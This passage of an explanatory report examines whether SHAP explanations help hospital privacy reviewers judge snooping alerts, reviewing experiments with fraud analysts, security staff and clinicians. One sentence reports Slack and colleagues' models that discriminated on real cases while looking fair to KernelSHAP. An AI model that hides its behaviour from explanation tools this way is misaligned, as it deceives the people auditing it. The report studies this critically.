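The comparison also explains why two equally important features can have bars of different lengths. Suppose a detector adds one point for a night access and one for an outside user, and that 20% of accesses happen at night and 5% involve outside users. For an access with both features, SHAP attributes 0.80 to the hour and 0.95 to the outside user. Some researchers see such differences as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues defend them because the rarer value is further from its average and therefore explains more of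 the difference from the average score.

Kumar and colleagues point out that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that SHAP's comparison may not be the one they have in mind. SHAP explains why the score differs from the average, but there may be no case with an average score. In the earlier roster example, no access scored the average of 0.20.

Comparisons with very different cases can give a bar to a fact that made no difference. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a three-feature rule that translates easily to access alerts:

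- If the user works for the patient's own provider, flag the access only if the record is restricted.
- If the user works for another provider, flag it only if there is no referral.

A doctor at the patient's own provider opens an unrestricted record with no referral on file. The rule does not flag the access, and a referral would not have changed that. But if every combination of the three facts is equally common, the missing referral still gets a SHAP bar of +0.125. The doctor's provider gets −0.25 and the unrestricted record −0.375, so the three bars add up to the difference between the rule's average output of 0.5 and its output of 0 here.

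The missing referral gets a bar because SHAP also averages over orders in which the software adds it before the doctor's provider. At that point the doctor could still be from another provider, so the missing referral makes a flag more likely. If the background data contained only staff from the patient's own provider, the referral's bar would be zero.

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the model's output. They conclude that Shapley values are inadequate for explanations because irrelevant features can get nonzero values while relevant ones get zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no rules with any number of features.

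Later work in this line of criticism is less sweeping. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) finds the fault in the value function, which determines what happens when a feature is missing, rather than in the Shapley rule for dividing the result among features. It proposes value functions that avoid the known problems. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires a corrected score to be zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

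Defenders of the usual versions of SHAP reply that the right value function depends on the question. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional baselines are right in general, because some users want to understand the model and others want to understand the data. This is a good defence of SHAP for analysts who choose their own question, but it helps a reviewer less, because someone else has chosen the question and the chart may not show it.

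### Misreading signs, colours and units

When SHAP's tool for trees is used to explain an Isolation Forest, a negative bar means that a feature made the access more unusual. A reviewer used to risk charts might see −3.0 beside the days since discharge and conclude that the discharge date counts in the staff member's favour. In fact, the discharge date made the access easier to isolate, and therefore more unusual. Colours can add to the confusion, because many SHAP charts use red or pink for positive values and blue for negative ones.

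The units can be just as misleading. A bar has the same units as the model's output, which could be a probability or its log-odds, as *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* explains. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A bar of +1 in log-odds raises a probability of 5% to about 12.5% and a probability of 50% to about 73%, so it would be wrong to read the bar as adding one percentage point.

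A reader who gets the sign and units right can still misread a positive bar as meaning that a higher feature value would raise the score further. Kumar and colleagues show why this is wrong with a curve that peaks at 1. For an input of 1, the bar is positive because the output is above average, but any higher input lowers the output. Similarly, an access 35 days after discharge might score high, while one at 42 days might score lower because many patients return for follow-up appointments after six weeks.

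Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that the sign of the SHAP bar is misleading for between a quarter and a half of the curves in a family of simple ones. In those cases, the bar is positive where the curve is falling or negative where it is rising.

### Taking a plausible explanation as proof

A detector of unusual accesses will list unusual features for every alert, including the false ones. In the earlier example, all 104 alerts would come with such a list, and 100 of the alerts would be false. A reviewer who sees that the nurse worked elsewhere and opened the record at night, weeks after the patient left, might wrongly conclude that the alert must be right. These features are consistent with snooping, but also with covering a shift, so the reviewer could check for a referral.

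Haufe and colleagues describe the same temptation in medicine, where a radiologist would probably trust an AI's cancer diagnosis if its explanation highlighted tissue the radiologist also considered cancerous. They argue that experts cannot reliably check a model this way, because a sound model may rely on suppressors that look irrelevant.

Clinicians seem to find SHAP charts reassuring. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 10 of the 15 heart specialists and nurses said the chart matched their own clinical reasoning, and nine said it helped them judge the prediction's accuracy. But a SHAP chart contains no information about accuracy. It shows how the model reached its output, and it would be just as complete if the prediction were wrong.

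A plausible explanation may not describe how the model normally behaves. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against people on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial combinations of feature values that KernelSHAP creates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair. A hospital is unlikely to meet deliberate deception, but its detector may also behave oddly on combinations that never occur.

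### Taking global importance as proof that the detector works

Developers often rank features by "global importance", the average size of each feature's bars over many accesses. This ranking shows only which inputs move the scores most. Someone who sees provider mismatch at the top might conclude, as Hoang in effect did, that the detector has found a good sign of misuse, but developers would need to investigate a sample of accesses to learn whether provider mismatch helps them find misuse.

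A low rank can also mislead. Suppose a detector adds 0.50 to the score when the employee and the patient share a home address, which happens in 1 access in 1,000, and 0.05 when the access is at night, which happens in 1 in 5. The address feature has a bar of about 0.50 in the rare accesses where the address is shared and almost zero elsewhere, so its bars average 0.001 in size. The night feature has a bar of 0.04 at night and −0.01 during the day, an average size of 0.016. The night feature therefore ranks far above the address feature, although a shared address adds ten times as much to the score as a night access does. A developer who removed low-ranking features could lose one of the best clues to snooping.

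Kumar and colleagues recount an example from Passi and Jackson's fieldwork with a corporate data science team. The team presented a model to project managers, who immediately judged it useful based on its list of important features. Some features matched their business intuition, which they took as a good sign. A data scientist explained the counterintuitive ones by saying that models use "a lot of complex math" to reveal things people may not know, but by that reasoning almost any list could count in the model's favour.

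### Expecting another method to give the same reasons

A reviewer might write in the case file, "The main reason for the alert was the time since discharge," but another explanation method could have put a different feature first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. When two methods explained the same prediction, the median correlation between their feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem. A more careful note would be, "With this version of SHAP and this background data, the time since discharge had the largest bar."

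Approximating Shapley values can also change how inputs are ranked. Huang and Marques-Silva found that rankings from the SHAP software almost never matched rankings based on exact Shapley values. They calculated the exact values by assuming that every combination of inputs is equally likely, so different assumptions about the data may explain part of the mismatch.

Correlated inputs cause problems even when SHAP values are calculated exactly. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant feature changes the other features' bars when SHAP uses a conditional baseline. For example, a simpler detector might use only M and H, with the same averages as before: 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with M alone, 0.20 with H alone and 0.60 with both. We then add a third input, a night-roster flag that always matches H.

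| | Without the roster flag | With the roster flag |
|---|---|---|
| M (other provider) | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| H (night-time) | 0.200 | 0.083 |
| Night roster | | 0.083 |
| Total | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The access and its score haven't changed, but M's bar is now four times as long as H's instead of one and a half times. Even added together, the two night-time bars come to 0.167, not the original 0.200.

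Retraining the detector can also change the ranking. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, the detector may rely on one after the first training run and on the other after the next, with equally good results. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, with such inputs, no ranking of features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. For example, a ranking could stay stable by treating the two inputs as tied, but it would then be incomplete because it wouldn't put every feature in order.

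Retraining a model can change its explanations substantially. *Signal or noise?* compared explanations from neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. The networks all performed well and differed only in the random numbers used to start training, yet their explanations had an average correlation of only 0.52. If a vendor retrains a detector every month, the main reason shown on an alert could change even though the staff's behaviour hasn't.

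One remedy is to show related inputs as a single bar. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated features can make feature-by-feature attributions fail, even for very simple functions, while attributions for whole groups can still work. An alert could combine the hour and the roster into one "time of access" bar.

### Studies of people reading SHAP charts

Technical training does not prevent these mistakes. According to Kumar and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists who used interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. Many misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Reviewers in a privacy office will usually have less training in machine learning than these participants.

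No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored clinicians' readings of SHAP charts against correct answers. Researchers have mostly asked clinicians whether they find the charts clear and useful. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 12 of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first among three kinds of explanation, and 14 said it helped them understand the prediction. But seven were confused about some part of the chart, such as what a SHAP value means, including at least six of the 14 who said it helped. All had received a short introduction to the chart, and most called it intuitive once the interviewers had clarified the labels.

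*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied SHAP in daily use at a hospital in Taiwan, where software showed 156 nurses explanations of their shift assignments. About 53% looked at the explanations regularly, and those who did tended to be more satisfied. The link could exist because nurses who liked the system were more willing to explore it. The main outcomes were scheduling time, errors and satisfaction, not whether nurses understood the explanations.

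An earlier study shows how an attempt to make SHAP clearer can introduce a new misreading. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life in ALS* (Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that estimates the risk of poor quality of life for people with ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Its first version used a "force plot", which places pink and blue segments along one line to show what raised and lowered the probability. Eight of the 28 invited clinicians answered a survey. Five agreed that the picture helped them understand the predictions and three were neutral, but only three agreed that the explanation increased their trust.

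Antoniadi and colleagues concluded that clinicians need words alongside SHAP values. They replaced the force plot with a bar chart and described each feature's effect in a sentence. They also stopped saying that a feature lowered "the probability" of poor quality of life and said instead that it was "associated with a lower risk" of it. The new phrase is easier to read, but it describes the patient's risk rather than the model's output, and a SHAP value is evidence only about the output. Replacing "raised the anomaly score" with "associated with a higher risk of snooping" in an access alert would be the same mistake.

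Other formats need careful labels too. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also included a table of three "what-if" cases, each showing how different blood results would change the predicted risk. The table avoids the subtraction error because the software calculates each new prediction. But six of the 15 participants first read the three rows as one patient's results over time.

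## Do explanations help people who review alerts?

A reviewer who reads a SHAP chart correctly may still make no better decisions with it than without it. To test whether the chart helps, researchers have to compare reviewers who see it with reviewers who see the same alert and score but no explanation (the model-only condition). Otherwise, any improvement could come from the score rather than the chart.

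No published experiment appears to have made this comparison with people who review hospital access alerts. The nearest evidence comes from students who judged simplified alerts, analysts who checked online orders for fraud, and security operations centre staff, who watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks.

### Accuracy with and without SHAP

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, ran two experiments with 159 participants, mostly students. The first involved 102 undergraduates taking a machine-learning course. A model had predicted from five census facts that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each prediction served as an alert, and the students had to say whether it was right. They judged each of ten alerts twice, first using the facts and the model's confidence score, then again after seeing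 a SHAP chart.

The students were right 59% of the time before they saw the chart and 61% afterwards. Weerts and colleagues had set five percentage points as the smallest difference that would matter, and a statistical test showed that the true difference was smaller than that. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, which can happen because an experiment is too small. On a separate set of alerts, SHAP made no meaningful difference to the mental effort the students reported.

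But the students had already given an answer before the chart appeared, and some may have been reluctant to change it. The second experiment avoided this problem by showing its 57 participants, mainly graduate and PhD students, each alert only once, either with SHAP or without it. The alerts were predictions about pupils' mathematics results, based on 13 facts. Again SHAP made no significant difference to accuracy, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer or more than doubling them.

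The charts did change which facts people considered. SHAP seemed to affect people's reasoning in 5 of the 14 alerts. For one pupil, SHAP gave a large value to the number of absences. Of the 29 participants who saw this chart, 11 mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who judged the alert without it. In the first experiment, students who found an explanation intuitive made the mistake of treating it as evidence that the prediction was correct.

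Professionals might use explanations better than students. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations with three fraud analysts who reviewed real orders from an online retailer. The analysts first saw only the order data, then the data with a model's fraud score, and then both with an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a tool based on the Saabas technique.

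The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the order data. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations to the score recovered only part of the lost accuracy. For a company that already shows its analysts a score, this may be a reason to add explanations, but it is also a reason to consider removing the score.

### Counting errors in money

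Half the orders in that experiment were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see, and a mistake counted the same whatever the order was worth. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024). They used the same retailer and three analysts, but new orders. The retailer's software automatically approves low-risk orders and declines high-risk ones, so analysts mainly review the ones in between. In the new experiment, 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work, and the analysts could also escalate an order to a senior colleague.

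The main measure was "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. It depends on three estimates:

- An approved legitimate order is worth four times its price, because the customer's future business is worth another three times the price.
- A blocked legitimate order costs 0.8 times its price. The retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business, and 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8.
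- An approved fraudulent order costs three times its price, which covers the lost goods, card-processing charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

If *B* is the total price of the legitimate orders that analysts block, *F* that of the fraudulent orders they approve, and *L* that of all legitimate orders, then

regret = (0.8 × *B* + 3 × *F*) / (4 × *L*)

For example, suppose 3 of 20 orders of $100 each are fraudulent, and the 17 legitimate orders could bring in $6,800. An analyst who blocks two legitimate orders and approves one fraudulent one loses $460, a regret of 6.8%. An analyst who blocks no legitimate orders and approves two fraudulent ones makes fewer mistakes but loses more money: $600, a regret of 8.8%.

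The experiment had seven arms with 500 orders each. Three arms used explanations from TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME, one method per arm, and two others used deliberately useless explanations.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 9.5% | 79 | 77% | 49% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82% | 49% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 82% | 38% |
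| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 81% | 41% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83% | 39% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 83% | 39% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81% | 30% |

No explanation method significantly changed regret or accuracy compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP increased the analysts' average time per order from 51 to 67 seconds, and TreeInterpreter had a similar effect. A business that pays analysts by the hour would therefore pay more per review with these explanations, without a measurable benefit.

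The accuracy column shows why the money-based measure was needed. Someone who approved every order unread would be right about 85% of the time, which is more accurate than the reviewers in any arm of the table. A reviewer who dismissed all 104 access alerts in the earlier example would score well on accuracy for the same reason.

Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% with TreeSHAP. This difference could be chance, because 500 orders contain only about 75 fraudulent ones, so it amounts to about eight cases. The experiment gave no sign that explanations help analysts catch fraud, but it was too small to show whether they make analysts miss more of it.

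Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2021 result to their more realistic design. The fraud rate alone doesn't seem to explain it. If half their orders had been fraudulent and the analysts had made each kind of mistake at the same rate as in their study, TreeSHAP would still have lowered accuracy, from about 69% with the score alone to about 64%, whereas Jesus and colleagues found a gain. Analysts may behave differently when fraud is common or when they cannot escalate a case. Chance could also explain part of the difference, because there were so few fraudulent orders.

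### Placebo explanations

The two useless kinds of explanation served as placebos. One listed features the researchers had picked at random. The other listed details that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of the customer's IP address. If merely seeing an explanation made analysts think harder, the placebos would help as much as TreeSHAP.

Regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, about the same as with the score alone or with TreeSHAP. The content of the explanations therefore made no measurable difference to the quality of decisions.

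Real explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and real explanations raised this by over ten percentage points. Placebo explanations left it close to 24%. The analysts also rated the available information as much worse with placebos than with no explanation, although they had the same order data and score. They could evidently tell which explanations were meaningful, but this did not help them identify fraudulent orders.

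With only three analysts, the researchers could not put different people in different arms. They assigned orders to arms at random, but all three analysts went through the arms in the same sequence: data only, then the score, then the explanations, with TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. Practice may therefore explain some of the early improvement from 79 to 51 seconds.

Practice should have made the analysts faster, so it can't explain why they then slowed down with TreeSHAP. They may have needed time to get used to reading explanations again, although they had already seen SHAP in the 2021 study. Confidence also tended to rise during the experiment, so the order of the conditions may have exaggerated the effect of the explanations on confidence. The order is unlikely to account for the whole effect, because confidence was lower again with the placebos at the end.

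The slowdown of about 16 seconds remained when the researchers adjusted for differences between the analysts, so it is less likely that one slow reader produced the result. Still, we can't tell from three people at one retailer how other analysts would respond. In interviews afterwards, the three asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and for a screen that used the explanations to display the relevant data more prominently.

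### Confidence without accuracy

A larger study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues avoided the fixed order. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, who judged whether cases from five datasets were risky. The datasets covered pregnancy, credit, home loans, income and card payments. Everyone saw the model's score, usually with a chart of the four largest SHAP bars and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The software randomly varied which of the eight Shapley formulations it used, and included cases with no explanation for comparison.

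The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1.5 for confidence means that the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.5 times as high with an explanation as without one, and a ratio of 1 means no change. People can't rate the clarity of an explanation they haven't seen, so the clarity ratios compare each formulation with the average.

| Shapley formulation | Confidence | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
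| Conditional | 1.58 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.55 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Fixed baseline (averages) | 1.49 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| Filtered by model output | 1.30 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Fixed baseline (zeros) | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.57 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| Marginal | 1.11 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| Uniform | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

None of the formulations significantly changed accuracy, but the estimates do not rule out effects large enough to matter in practice. For the marginal version, which the SHAP library uses when a programmer supplies background data, the plausible range of the odds ratio for a correct judgement is roughly 0.53 to 1.09. The accuracy of a reviewer who is right 70% of the time without explanations could fall to 55% or rise to 72% with them. A large benefit from this version looks unlikely, but harm remains possible.

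According to the abstract, explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", but the table supports a weaker claim. All eight ratios are above 1, so the direction is consistent. But only the top three show a large increase. The filtered version shows a smaller one, and the other four, including the marginal version, are close enough to 1 that chance could explain them. A hospital that uses the marginal version therefore has less reason to expect overconfident reviewers than the abstract suggests.

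Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the rise in confidence as a risk of automation bias, but people can feel surer without following more wrong outputs. To show automation bias directly, they would have to report whether participants accepted more of the model's wrong scores when given an explanation. They do report that accuracy fell sharply as the model's error grew, which could mean that participants accepted the model's wrong scores or that some cases were hard for both the participants and the model.

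In the clarity ratings, participants found the filtered version, which can compare a flagged access with unflagged ones, more confusing than average. This matters for access alerts because that comparison may be hard to read on a chart, even if it seems natural in theory.

Only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, which the abstract does not mention. Five of the seven authors list an affiliation with Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, and Feedzai staff also co-wrote both of the earlier fraud studies. The company has no obvious interest in reporting that explanations fail to help, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain the disappointing results. But the three studies come from overlapping teams, so their findings are not fully independent.

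### Being right and being able to say why

A privacy officer has to justify a decision as well as make it, since the clinician may challenge it at a tribunal. An explanation could be worthwhile if it improved the justification, even if it didn't lead to more correct decisions. None of the experiments above tested whether explanations improve justifications.

Security analysts often struggle to justify their decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six real cases from their own security operations centre. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was true or false and write down why. They had their usual tools but no AI or automatic explanations.

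The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 instances (83%) but gave a correct reason in only 22. The abstract's figure of 39% is out of the 57 correct decisions for which analysts wrote a reason; out of all 72 decisions, it is 31%. The paper is also inconsistent about one case, which is a false alarm in its table but a true alarm in a footnote. If the footnote is right, the analysts made the correct decision only 75% of the time.

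The gap was widest for an alarm caused by software developers' ordinary network traffic. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed it, but only one could explain what caused it. Many analysts complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or in a database of the company's equipment. The three who did best had compared several log fields and checked them against that database.

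Some of the analysts may have known the reason and written it badly. They were also short of time, all came from one centre, and the researchers had to judge what counted as a correct reason. Even so, the result suggests that a privacy officer could correctly dismiss an alert because it "looks like normal ward work" without finding the transfer or phone call that would justify closing the case. SHAP would provide that justification only if the reason for the score were also the reason for the access.

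Security staff see some value in attributions. Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, interviewed ten people who worked in or supported a security operations centre. They showed participants a conventional alert with the rule that triggered it, and three versions of a machine-learning alert, one with no explanation, one with LIME and one with SHAP. One participant said that SHAP and LIME showed "values (features) I never would have thought of checking", which matches the change in attention that Weerts and colleagues observed.

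But the participants also said that machine-learning alerts required more knowledge and skill, and as a group they didn't find either kind of alert faster to analyze. Many wanted to know more about the model than SHAP and LIME could show. They said a good alert includes something they can act on, a clear statement of what triggered it, and the results of earlier alerts of the same type. Eriksson and Grov recorded only opinions, so the interviews cannot show whether SHAP would have improved anyone's decisions.

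Explanations also give analysts more to check. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes Singh's 32 interviews with security professionals in health care, finance and other industries. The interviews suggest that AI tools can reduce the number of alerts but add the work of interpreting explanations and confidence scores. Police analysts seem to take on similar work. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), analysts who used AI to look for crimes by the same offender often checked its suggestions with their traditional methods, even though the tool showed which features each suggestion was based on.

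### Tools that help people find evidence

The clearer benefits come from tools that help reviewers gather facts. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes software that learns which background information analysts use for different alerts, then suggests what to look at. In a test with people who were not security analysts, a single round of suggestions raised accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time per task by 24%. Experienced reviewers might benefit less, because novices have the most to gain from being told where to look.

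In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) first watched five junior analysts at a commercial security operations centre carry out 400 investigations. The analysts often jumped between sources and skipped relevant information. In about half the investigations, for instance, they did not consider related or earlier alerts.

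The researchers then built a checklist into the alert software. It had tabs for what the alert's rule detects, related alerts, the computer involved and evidence of an attack. It fetched some of this information automatically. About a year later, four other junior analysts used the checklist on 18 of the same alerts.

For alerts from simulated attacks, the analysts with the checklist always considered related alerts, compared with half the time before. They also took a median of 5.5 steps instead of 8. Harmless alerts took no fewer steps, and some analysts kept looking for evidence after they had enough to dismiss the alert. The groups were small and worked a year apart, and the study measured how the analysts investigated, not whether they reached more correct conclusions. In an earlier experiment that Kersten and colleagues cite, following the same four steps raised the odds of a correct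 classification by 167%. With that increase, an analyst who was right 60% of the time would be right 80% of the time.

Unlike SHAP, which describes the model's score, the checklist gives reviewers evidence about the event. A hospital version would fetch the patient's appointments, the nurse's shifts and any earlier alerts about the same nurse and patient. This is closer to Fabbri and LeFevre's search for care-related reasons than to SHAP. No study has compared the two approaches directly, so we can't yet conclude that attributions add nothing to a tool that already gathers the evidence. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security alerts, reports a similar view, that explanations are more useful as part of an analyst's existing workflow than as a separate display.

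### From fraud review to access review

Justified alerts probably make up a much smaller share of a hospital's access alerts than fraudulent orders do of a fraud analyst's queue. In the earlier example, about 4% of alerts were justified, while 15% of the orders in the 2024 experiment were fraudulent. At 4%, an arm with 500 access alerts would contain about 19 justified ones. To get 75, as in the fraud study, a hospital would need almost 2,000 alerts in each arm. Even 75 cases were too few in that study to tell whether TreeSHAP made analysts miss more fraud.

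Access reviewers also get less reliable feedback than fraud reviewers. A cardholder usually disputes a fraudulent charge, so the retailer learns which approvals were mistakes, but a patient may never find out that a neighbour opened their record. If a hospital judged accuracy by its reviewers' own conclusions, an explanation that wrongly persuaded them would appear to have made them more accurate.

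The models also differ. A fraud model learns from past fraud, so its explanations list features that went with fraud before, while an unsupervised detector's explanations list only what was unusual. If explanations of the more relevant fraud score did not improve decisions, there is little reason to expect explanations of an anomaly score to do so on their own.

The harm from a mistake is also harder to express in money. A retailer can estimate what it loses by blocking a legitimate order, and the customer can often pay with another card. A nurse suspected of snooping has no similarly easy way out, and the reviewer or manager may know the nurse personally. Added confidence is more dangerous here because a reviewer who feels sure may dismiss a colleague's innocent explanation as an excuse.

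Explanations could save more time in access reviews than in fraud reviews. Fraud analysts have most of what they need on one screen and decide in about a minute, so an extra 16 seconds is a substantial delay. An access inquiry can involve checking a rota, reading a patient's chart and calling the ward. An explanation that led the reviewer to the right question sooner could save far more time than it took to read. The fraud experiments could not measure this because their analysts did not have to look for the evidence.

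## Do explanations help clinicians who receive AI advice?

Explanations tend to make clinicians more confident when they use AI advice, but improve their decisions only slightly, if at all. Experiments with doctors and sonographers have measured how much they trust the advice, how closely they follow it, how often they are right, and what they do when the advice is wrong. An explanation can change one of these without changing the others. The advice in these experiments was all about patients, so the results are only indirect evidence about access alerts.

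### Trust and confidence

Melanoma, a skin cancer, can look much like a harmless mole. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. It lists features such as black dots near the edge of the mole and outlines them on the image. The 116 participating clinicians diagnosed images in three phases: alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation.

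The paper reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system's diagnoses by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. But the average ratings, calculated from the paper's other figures, rose by only about 3.5%, from 6.72 to 6.95 for trust and from 7.52 to 7.78 for confidence. The larger percentages probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates increases. If one rating doubles from 2 to 4 and another halves from 4 to 2, the average change is +25%, although the average rating is still 3.

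Clinicians trusted the system much more when its diagnosis matched their own, giving it an average rating of 7.6, compared with 4.8 when the diagnoses differed. When the diagnoses matched, it made little difference to trust whether the system also gave the clinician's own reasons (correlation 0.09).

An explanation can also reduce trust by showing experts a line of reasoning they would not use. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the model's training data. After seeing the explanations, they agreed slightly less with "I trust the algorithm" (3.0 on a five-point scale, down from 3.3) and slightly more with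 "I distrust the algorithm" (3.1, up from 2.5).

Neither change was statistically significant, but the researchers saw no sign of the increase in trust they had expected. Confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.39. By the end of the study, participants were significantly less comfortable with using such software in their own practice. The model's average error was 9.4 days, compared with 23.5 days for participants working without help, so a participant who rejected its estimates because the explanations seemed strange would usually have been less accurate.

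### How far clinicians follow the advice

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often have to choose doses without an agreed right answer. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured whether advice changed the dose, not whether the dose was correct. 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients described on a computer. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a display of the inputs that had mattered most.

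The AI's advice clearly affected what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors who saw only the AI's suggestion prescribed fluid doses that differed from those of doctors without advice by an average of 90 ml an hour. When they also saw an explanation, the difference was 85 ml an hour. For the other drug, the difference was the same with or without an explanation.

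The measure ignores direction, so a dose 50 ml above the no-advice average counts the same as one 50 ml below it. It therefore doesn't show how closely doctors followed the AI. Nagendran and colleagues separately compared each prescription with the AI's suggested dose. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not prescribe doses closer to the AI's. Asking reviewers whether a SHAP chart affects their decisions could likewise fail to show whether it does.

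Nicolson and colleagues found a closer link between ratings and results. Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to become more accurate when they saw them, and those who didn't tended to become less accurate. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned following advice rather than accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues' finding is less certain because it comes from only ten people, who rated the explanations after finishing the task.

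*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) also reports a difference between clinicians' attitudes and behaviour. In the experiment, 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they were not familiar with it at all. Yet the more familiar clinicians tended to rate the recommendations as more useful.

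Eye-tracking records where people look, so researchers don't have to ask them what influenced them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 19 intensive-care doctors wear eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin. A screen recommended either a safe dose or a deliberately unsafe one, with four explanations beside it. The doctors' eyes settled on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group.

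The doctors evidently noticed the unsafe advice, but there was no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to examine it. They may have had little reason to, because each patient's explanations were identical in the safe and unsafe versions. Every condition included explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether they affected the doses.

### Accuracy when most advice is correct

Four experiments measured accuracy with an AI's output alone and then with an explanation added. Chanda and colleagues ran one, and Nicolson and colleagues ran another. The third, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, again tested explanations for melanoma diagnosis, with 76 dermatologists. A literature review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes the fourth, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, with heat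 maps of the image as explanations.

| Task | No AI | AI output only | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or mole, 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma or mole, 76 dermatologists | | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Age of a fetus, 10 clinicians (average error) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

Results were slightly better with explanations in all four experiments, but only the 2.8-point gain for the 76 dermatologists was statistically significant. In the experiments with a no-AI condition, most of the improvement came from the AI's output. Practice could explain part of the rest, because the explanations came last in at least three of the experiments. A small real benefit is still plausible, especially for explanations like the melanoma system's, which point to something the clinician can check on the image.

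Individual results also varied widely around these averages. In the first melanoma experiment, 52 clinicians became more accurate with explanations, 34 became less accurate and 30 stayed the same. Much of this variation could be chance, because each person judged only about 15 images per phase and one image could change a score by several points. Nicolson and colleagues had each participant judge 65 images per stage, and the differences were still large. One person's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit.

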